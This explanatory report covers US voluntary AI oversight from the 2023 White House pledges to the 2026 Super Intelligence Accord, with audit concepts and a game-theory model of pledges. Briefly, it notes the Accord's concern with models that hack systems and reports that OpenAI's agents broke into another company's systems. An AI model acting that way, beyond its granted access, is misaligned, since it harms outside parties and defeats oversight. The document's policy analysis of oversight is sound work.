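# Industry-led AI governance in the United States and the evidence on whether voluntary oversight works

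## What voluntary oversight is and what would count as evidence that it works

Voluntary oversight means that companies agree to check their own products and conduct, and to let outsiders check them too, without a law that compels them. In artificial intelligence (AI), it mainly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It relies on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and that carry no penalty of their own. Industry-led governance is the wider policy, under which companies write the standards for their own conduct and check that they meet them, while the government encourages but does not compel them. The US federal government follows this policy towards AI. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord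 on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

People disagree about whether voluntary oversight can work. Opponents of broad federal rules argue that the industry already takes steps to regulate itself and that more regulation would slow innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents both this position and the opposite one. Bruce Schneier, who lectures on public policy at Harvard, complained in TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* that the leading companies were "making the rules". Evidence can help assess both sides' claims about what companies do when nobody can force them.

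### From the 2023 pledges to 2026

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced at the White House that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments, published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming) and have outside experts do the same, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Biden's officials described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them as a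 stopgap until regulation on the same matters came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, when *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024.

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on training and testing. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and as of June 2025 Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2023 promises, which the order was supposed to build on, stayed in place. In June 2026 Trump told officials to write a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August,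 according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The Accord came eight weeks later, on terms that Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarized as "police yourselves".

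### Four ways to check a company

The most familiar check is the audit of a company's accounts, and its parts have counterparts in AI. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission explains the procedure to investors in *All About Auditors* (2002). A company's managers prepare the accounts. An outside accountant then compares them with a written rulebook, the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, by inspecting the books and records, watching how the company works, asking questions and seeking confirmations. An accountant who cannot conclude that the accounts are fair must either make the company change them or decline to issue the standard report.

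In this example, the rulebook is the standard, a written statement of what the work has to satisfy, and the right to open the books is access. The whole exercise is an audit, an independent check of a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a novice culture a dangerous pathogen. It is roughly like counting the stock in one warehouse, compared with auditing the accounts. A good result on the pathogen test does not show whether the company later released the same version of the model, or whether it has any rule about what to do after a bad result.

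*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes something like financial auditing for AI, distinguishes black-box access, in which an examiner can only put questions to a model and read the answers, from arrangements that give access to its reasoning, its internal workings or the company's documents. Black-box access is like letting an accountant read a company's annual report and write to its finance department, but not examine its accounts.

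Accreditation is formal recognition by an authority that an auditor is competent and independent. Independence matters as much as competence for an auditor, though Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment* defines accreditation in general by competence alone. Accountants need a licence, and firms that audit listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee them.

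According to *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the federal standards agency NIST, the maker (first party), the buyer (second party), an independent third party or the government can do the checking. AI calls for a slightly different division, because buyers can rarely look inside a model and a government body may check one either at the developer's invitation or with the power to enforce rules.

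A company can check itself. Its staff can see everything, which no outsider can, but their employer also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink and to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Many of these researchers work for organisations that examine AI companies or would like to, so they may benefit from recommending more outside examination, but the conflict of interest they describe inside companies is real.

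A company can hire a third party, meaning an outside examiner that it does not control. The examiner brings a new perspective and has a reputation to protect, but the fee can create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

A developer can also invite a government body to test its models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It does not depend on developers for fees, but it needs their permission to test and cannot order anyone to fix the problems it finds.

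A regulator with legal powers does not need a company's consent to demand documents, set rules or impose penalties. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts to do the examinations themselves and keep up with changes in AI, and they favour private auditors under public supervision.

Financial auditing shows that who checks a company is a separate matter from whether the company has a choice. A listed company pays a private firm to audit its accounts, but federal law requires the company to submit audited accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firm's work. Voluntary oversight of AI also uses private auditors, but companies are not obliged to be audited.

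### Three questions that people run together

An ecosystem for outside oversight consists of evaluators and auditors, standards to check against, access to systems, funding, and someone who acts on the findings. We could measure whether one exists by the share of frontier developers whose systems and practices an accredited outsider examined in the past year, against a written standard and with non-public information. The number of organisations that offer AI evaluations is a poor measure, because dozens could exist while all of them worked only from the public version of the product. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist".

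The ecosystem functions if examiners find problems and companies correct them. The number of faults found, though the natural thing to count, can settle little about whether this happens, as accounting shows. Every year the PCAOB re-examines a selection of audits by the largest firms and publishes the share in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), that share fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). EY's share fell from 37% to 28% to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

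The rate may have fallen to 8% because audits improved, but *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that inspections may have become more lenient. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the odds that chance alone produced the drop to 8% were about 1 in 14,000. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. The post concedes that its explanation is speculative because the law keeps the inspection process secret. The rate also doesn't describe all audits in any year, because inspectors pick audits largely by risk.

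The faults are also only indirect evidence of what investors care about. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after somebody discovers the error.

A better measure uses faults known independently of the evaluators. One can plant a flaw in a model and see whether evaluators catch it, or take every failure that later became public and see whether an earlier check had flagged it, then count how many the developer fixed and whether a retest confirmed the fix. Single successes are weaker evidence because they show that checking can work but not how much it misses. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart found safety problems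 before release that the developers then corrected.

Evidence that voluntary oversight works would have to show that commitments change companies' behaviour compared with what they would have done anyway. A count of signatories doesn't show this. Where the July text of the 2023 pledges mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company whose next model fell short of the leaders could sign without having to do any red-teaming. (In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.) A count of published policies is only slightly better evidence. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published safety frameworks, meaning rules for which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them, but added that implementation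 "can be mixed".

Companies' own accounts have the same weakness. In 2024 TechTarget asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet their commitments. Four did not reply. Amazon pointed to invisible watermarks in its image generator, Microsoft pointed to a larger red team, and OpenAI said that the commitments had "helped guide our work". These accounts may all be true, but Amazon, for example, might have added the watermarks even if it had never signed.

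### The counterfactual problem

A company can keep a voluntary pledge without changing its conduct. For example, a hypothetical developer called Larkfield runs 40 safety tests on each new model in 2025, signs a pledge in January 2026 to test its models before release, and again runs 40 that year. Larkfield complies fully, but the pledge appears to have had no effect. A second hypothetical developer, Brackwater, runs no tests in 2025, signs the same pledge and runs 15 in 2026. Brackwater still runs fewer tests than Larkfield, but it is the only one of the two whose conduct changed.

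Comparing each firm with its own past doesn't solve this. Suppose a rival's quick releases had tempted Larkfield's managers to cut the tests to 20, and only the embarrassment of breaking a public promise stopped them. Larkfield would still have run 40 tests in each year, but the pledge would have accounted for 20 of them. Brackwater may have started testing because a large customer insisted. The effect of a pledge is the number of tests a firm ran after signing, minus the number it would have run in the same year had it not signed, and nobody observes that second number.

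To estimate what companies would have done without a pledge, researchers in other fields usually compare them with similar firms that did not sign. That comparison works poorly for the 2023 pledges because the White House recruited the leading companies, which leaves few comparable firms outside, and those most willing to sign may be those that were already careful. Some of the signers certainly were. Within days of the announcement, the law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described red-teaming as "a practice in which many AI companies already engage".

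The White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the signatories on their publicly disclosed conduct. The paper recommends that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment, including whether it changed what they did. Such reports would help, but they would still rely on each company's own account of what it would have done without the commitment.

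A pledge to do what one already does can still be useful because it can make backsliding riskier. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks such a public promise. Such a threat might keep Larkfield at 40.

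### The kinds of evidence

No single measure can answer all three questions, so the evidence must be of several kinds. Experiments in other industries give the most direct evidence of cause and effect because researchers can randomly assign firms or auditors to different arrangements, creating the comparison that AI lacks. But they cannot show that AI companies would respond as those firms did. Theory helps with this by identifying the conditions under which self-regulation should hold or fail.

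Federal studies and observation of evaluators at work can help show whether the ecosystem exists. The studies can show the country's capacity on a given date, but in this field that information is out of date within months. Observing evaluators shows what access they actually got and what they found, but only at companies that let them in and as far as their contracts allow them to talk.

Scorecards compare promises with published conduct for many companies at once. They cannot distinguish a firm that did nothing from one that did not publish what it did, and Larkfield would get full marks. Case histories of what companies did when keeping a promise was against their interests come closer to showing what they would have done without the promise, because they had a reason to break it. There are few such cases, and the dramatic ones get the most attention. Incident records show which failures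 got past the checks and how long disclosure took, but not how many failures went unnoticed. Where a law in one place imposes a duty that is only a promise in another, one can compare what companies do under each, unless they follow the stricter rule everywhere.

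## What US national policy asks of AI companies

In the year to December 2026, the Trump administration set out its policy on advanced AI in two executive orders, a list of recommendations to Congress, an unpublished framework for reviewing new models, and the Accord. These documents show the arrangements the government is counting on, namely what companies have promised, who checks that they comply, who sees the results, and what happens to a company that breaks its promises. They cannot show whether voluntary oversight works.

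### Removing state rules first

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025, contains no requests to AI companies. Its stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and it instructs only federal officials, mostly on matters concerning the states. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation naming state laws that conflict with the policy. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

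Only one clause of Trump's order could lead to a rule for companies. It tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws, but the order requires the commission only to consider it. The order threatens consequences for states that pass strict AI laws but sets none for developers that hide bad test results.

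Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation. On 20 March 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its only sentence on who should oversee AI says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", but should rely on the regulators that already oversee particular sectors and on industry-led standards. Companies and other interested parties write such standards together, usually through private bodies. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates much of that work in the United States, singled out the sentence the same day in *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (ANSI, 2026).

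A sector regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration can judge a medical device that uses AI, but a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon belongs to no sector. Under this plan, industry-led standards would be the main check on such a model, and a company that ignored a standard would face a penalty only if a law or contract referred to it. The White House made one other request to Congress about frontier models, which was to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them, partly by consulting their developers.

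The White House supports some legal requirements. In the same recommendations, it asked Congress to require companies to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm on services that minors are likely to use. But it also wanted to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. Congress had not enacted the plan by July 2026.

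### Thirty days for the government to look

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and it strictly limited the model's release. The warning sped up the administration's work on AI security, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In late May the White House invited top AI executives to see Trump sign an order on AI security, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

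The order sets out a procedure in which every step is optional. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it passes a threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and they get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which could come before public release, although news reports often describe the period as ending with public release.

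Under the order, the government assesses models and shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for telling the public. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule, because under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It also has no instructions for officials on what to do when a model performs alarmingly well. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The only threat of punishment comes from existing criminal law, which Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing against people who use AI to break into computers.

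Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned its clients not to take the word "voluntary" at face value. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them as it can on an ordinary federal rule. The firm also expected participation to become the normal standard of care once most large developers took part, and thought companies that stayed out might face informal pressure.

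Within weeks, the government applied formal pressure. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals, saying that users could bypass the safeguards. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both models and made changes to meet the objections. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access one customer at a time, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese-language report for the business news outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance", in which companies have no real room to refuse once officials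 decide that a model threatens national security.

If developers submit their models for review when the government could impose an export ban, their cooperation shows little about what they would do if a promise were all that bound them.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework within the 60 days allowed by the June order, but on 3 August the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed it at the White House. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). 高 reported that those present were still discussing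 whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

Outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan's sources described a review of closed models (which users can reach only through the developer's own service) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though one source said officials had clearly defined neither term. Developers may submit a model, as close to launch-ready as possible, for up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of the model during that time.

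If the reports are right, that last condition is more demanding than anything in the June order. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and outsiders rarely check it during that period. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while running partly on an unreleased model. A developer that submits only a nearly finished model may already have used earlier versions for months.

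The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan pointed out that this excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Excluding them may be unavoidable, since the government cannot expect a Chinese company to give the NSA an unreleased model, but the framework also exempts American open-weight developers, who could share theirs.

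The rules and results are not public, and no penalty for declining is publicly known. The reviews may not be entirely new. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The Accord

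*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the Accord to a conversation between Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg spoke to Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and circulated a draft that Huang and administration officials helped shape. Days later, on 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the Accord at a White House lunch.

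The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists, among those who came to the lunch but did not sign, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 pledges. Apple, which joined those pledges in July 2024, was not at the lunch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

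Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quoted most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
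2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

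Banks and listed companies have long worked this way, with managers running the controls, others testing them and directors overseeing both. For AI, this means the company checks itself twice, a firm it chooses checks it once, and its own directors see the result. National Law Review noted that the Accord contains no penalties, government certification or federal agency to supervise compliance.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Earlier that day he had promised that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but this does not commit them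 to supporting a bill. They added that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, went further and said that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety.

The Accord may have changed little for some signatories. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WBOI, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously committed to independent evaluators, according to Eastland. As with the 2023 pledges, a company could comply without changing what it was already doing. The Accord is more likely to affect signatories that had no outside auditor or board safety committee before signing.

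It did mark a change in the administration. Eastland reported that officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to examine AI models, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Those at the lunch included David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, who had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

### What the Accord leaves undefined

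The closest thing to an audit standard in the Accord is the phrase "operating as intended", which could mean as intended by the company itself. Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has a control that scans one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. An auditor who confirms that rate can report that the control is operating as intended, although 999 of every thousand sessions go unscanned. The text also allows a stricter auditor to fail the scanner on the grounds that the Accord's controls are there to ensure that models do not hack anything. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, so they may produce a common standard, but they are also the companies being audited.

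The auditor's qualifications are also unsettled. National Law Review found no definition of an independent auditor or of what independence requires, and no rules on how the auditor should test, what it must report or whether anyone publishes the findings. The government neither selects nor approves auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories agreed on no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both announce clean audits after very different examinations.

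The scope is just as loosely defined. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose an evaluation, which is much narrower than an audit. The signatories did not specify what access the examiner gets, and an evaluator with only black-box access could hardly tell whether a company's internal monitoring works. Nor did they specify whether the audit covers unreleased models that a company uses internally. The board committee must ensure that the company remedies the issues, but the text does not describe what the committee should do about a serious one, such as whether to delay a release.

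### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates either. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow it up, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. As of early October nothing gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said the force had 120 days to recommend how the federal government should oversee AI, with a preference for voluntary standards.

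The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

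On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement, and a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) quotes the statement.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firmly the statement puts it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
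| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The companies "agreed" to announce it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The signatories "committed" to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim to" |

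These dates make the Accord easier to check, because by New Year anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a public deadline. But there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Companies only have to hire an auditor by 31 December, so an auditor hired that day could still be planning the work in the summer of 2027 without the company breaking its commitment.

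The sequence is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards, which are internal, so each company writes its own. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like watching the models continuously. The two jobs need different people and different access. As of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary.

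### The case for self-policing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers the most developed defence of the Accord. It argues that a public voluntary promise lets companies adapt as the technology changes, and that auditors may find faulty procedures before anyone is harmed. It also argues that because companies choose their auditors, the government need not license them, which avoids the usual problems of licensing. National Law Review makes a similar case for flexible requirements, because a rule about how to build a model could soon be obsolete, while a requirement to have working controls and test them would last longer.

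This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against a legal duty, because a law could also require working controls and an outside audit and leave the details to the companies. National Law Review suggests that the Accord may matter most as a model for such legislation.

Another argument for industry-led governance is that developers have technical knowledge that regulators lack. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the freedom to innovate under the Accord also helps developers find better safety methods. Few critics dispute that companies know their models best, but a company that knows about a danger may still not want to delay a product because of it.

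Speed is a third attraction. The Accord was signed days after a dinner, while Amodei has warned that Congress could take years to pass a law, by which time AI may have changed beyond recognition. But the companies took another nine weeks to agree on dates, the first of which falls three months after the lunch.

Defenders also argue that a voluntary promise could be enforced. Cato suggests, as Davis Wright Tremaine did about the 2023 pledges, that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that publicly promised an audit and then did not have one. Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force makes this a little more plausible. But the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove that a company broke it. A company that hired no auditor would be an easy case, while one that hired a friendly auditor for two weeks might have kept its word. Microsoft and Amazon signed nothing, so they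 made no promise in the Accord to break. Eastland reads the Accord as suggesting what companies "should" do, but it ends by saying that they "are committed to doing this", so its wording could support either side in a legal dispute.

Competition with China is the decisive argument for Trump. The December 2025 order describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. On the day of the Accord, he said that the race would have no second place and, at the launch of a government chatbot, that "we're leading by a lot". The lead looked smaller to investors in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in some areas at a fraction of the price. A smaller lead could strengthen his argument because it is easier to lose.

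Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at Harvard, draws the opposite conclusion from the race. He thinks race dynamics drive developers to make unsafe decisions, and that only liability, regulation and a change in those dynamics can reduce the harm. Maria Basso, who works on AI at the World Economic Forum, disputes that rules slow companies down. She told Yicai that research shows well-made regulation encourages innovation, though she added that it is hard to work out what good regulation looks like for AI. The dispute depends on how many days or weeks an outside audit would delay a new model, and neither side has offered an estimate.

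The other complaint in the order is that fifty different state regimes burden companies, especially start-ups. One national rule would remedy this, but that isn't a reason to make the rule voluntary.

### The case against it

The most common objection is conflict of interest. Under the Accord, the company writes the controls and chooses and pays the auditor. Zuckerberg drafted the promises, which apply to his own company. After that summer's hacking incidents, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said the consequences of such incidents would only grow as models improved. National Law Review replies that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review if there are safeguards for the auditor's independence and the scope of the work, which the Accord does not define.

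A company may have a very large financial incentive to release a model that worries its testers. The board committee is a partial safeguard because testers can take their concerns to independent directors who do not run the product. But those directors still answer to shareholders, who also profit from the release.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people with different views on regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote of the August framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the job publicly. Five Democratic senators demanded that the White House explain its criteria. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a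 "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

A Semafor columnist wrote that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods, and that doing so for AI doesn't inspire confidence. But he thought the government had little to hide yet, and compared the present state of AI testing to aviation in the 1920s. Classifying the benchmarks themselves is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might help attackers. However, the need to keep the test questions secret does not explain why the public cannot know which models qualify, which officials decide or how many developers have taken part.

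The last objection is that the arrangement favours the companies already involved. Cato supports it but concedes that smaller developers had no say in rules that may come to govern them, and that a new frontier developer could decline to follow them. Nolan found smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would come to prefer models with the government's approval, which theirs could not get. Ropes & Gray saw a similar risk in giving trusted partners the strongest models first, because those companies gain an advantage over the ones that wait. Companies outside the August briefing had to decide whether to opt in to a framework they had not read. However, open-weight models are exempt from a 30-day review, which Nolan noted could help companies trying to catch up.

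Large developers are also divided over voluntary oversight. 高 reported that OpenAI wants Congress to replace state laws with one national standard, and that Google wants an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. Anthropic goes furthest, calling for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is private and regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

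## Theory and experiments on self-regulation in other industries

The Accord is too new to have a record, so its defenders and critics mostly argue from principle. There is more evidence from other industries. American chemical makers and nuclear operators have policed themselves for decades, and researchers have compared companies that joined such schemes with companies that did not. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised experiment on auditors. The results range from apparent success to schemes whose members polluted more than non-members, and game theory helps explain why they vary.

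### Why companies break pledges they want everyone to keep

The two hypothetical developers, Larkfield and Brackwater, each choose whether to build their next model carefully or fast. The table shows what each pair of choices is worth to each developer.

| | Brackwater is careful | Brackwater is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield is careful** | 3 each | Larkfield 0, Brackwater 4 |
| **Larkfield is fast** | Larkfield 4, Brackwater 0 | 1 each |

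Both companies would rather be careful and get 3 each than go fast and get 1 each. But if Brackwater is careful, Larkfield gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If Brackwater goes fast, Larkfield gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Larkfield therefore does better by going fast whatever Brackwater does. The same is true for Brackwater, so both go fast and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

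A signed pledge to be careful does not change any of the numbers in the table. Both companies may have signed sincerely, but each still earns more by breaking the pledge, even if it is certain that the other will keep it.

If a company caught going fast faces a penalty of 2, and *q* is the chance of detection, going fast against a careful rival is worth 4 − 2*q* on average, while being careful is worth 3. Being careful is therefore better only if *q* exceeds one half. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 1 − 2*q* and being careful is worth 0, so the threshold is again one half. With a 40% chance of detection, a company still gains by going fast against a careful rival (3.2 versus 3), but with a 60% chance it loses (2.8 versus 3).

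In general, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed what a company gains by cheating, which is 1 in this example. A penalty of 10 would work with any chance of detection above 10%. A penalty below 1 would fail even if detection were certain. Auditors and penalties therefore can't replace each other. An auditor raises the chance of detection, but this doesn't deter cheating if the company faces no penalty. The Accord's four layers of controls and audits all address detection, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as customers who leave, employees who quit or a regulator.

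Companies that compete repeatedly have another way to keep each other honest. Suppose each of two companies stays careful as long as the other does, and goes fast for good after the first breach. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps its word gets 3 every time. If *d* is the chance of another round, keeping the pledge is the better choice when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* is at least one third. This requires no regulator or fines, but each company has to see what the other did and expect the contest to continue. If a developer thinks the next model could settle the race for good, it puts *d* near zero, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter it.

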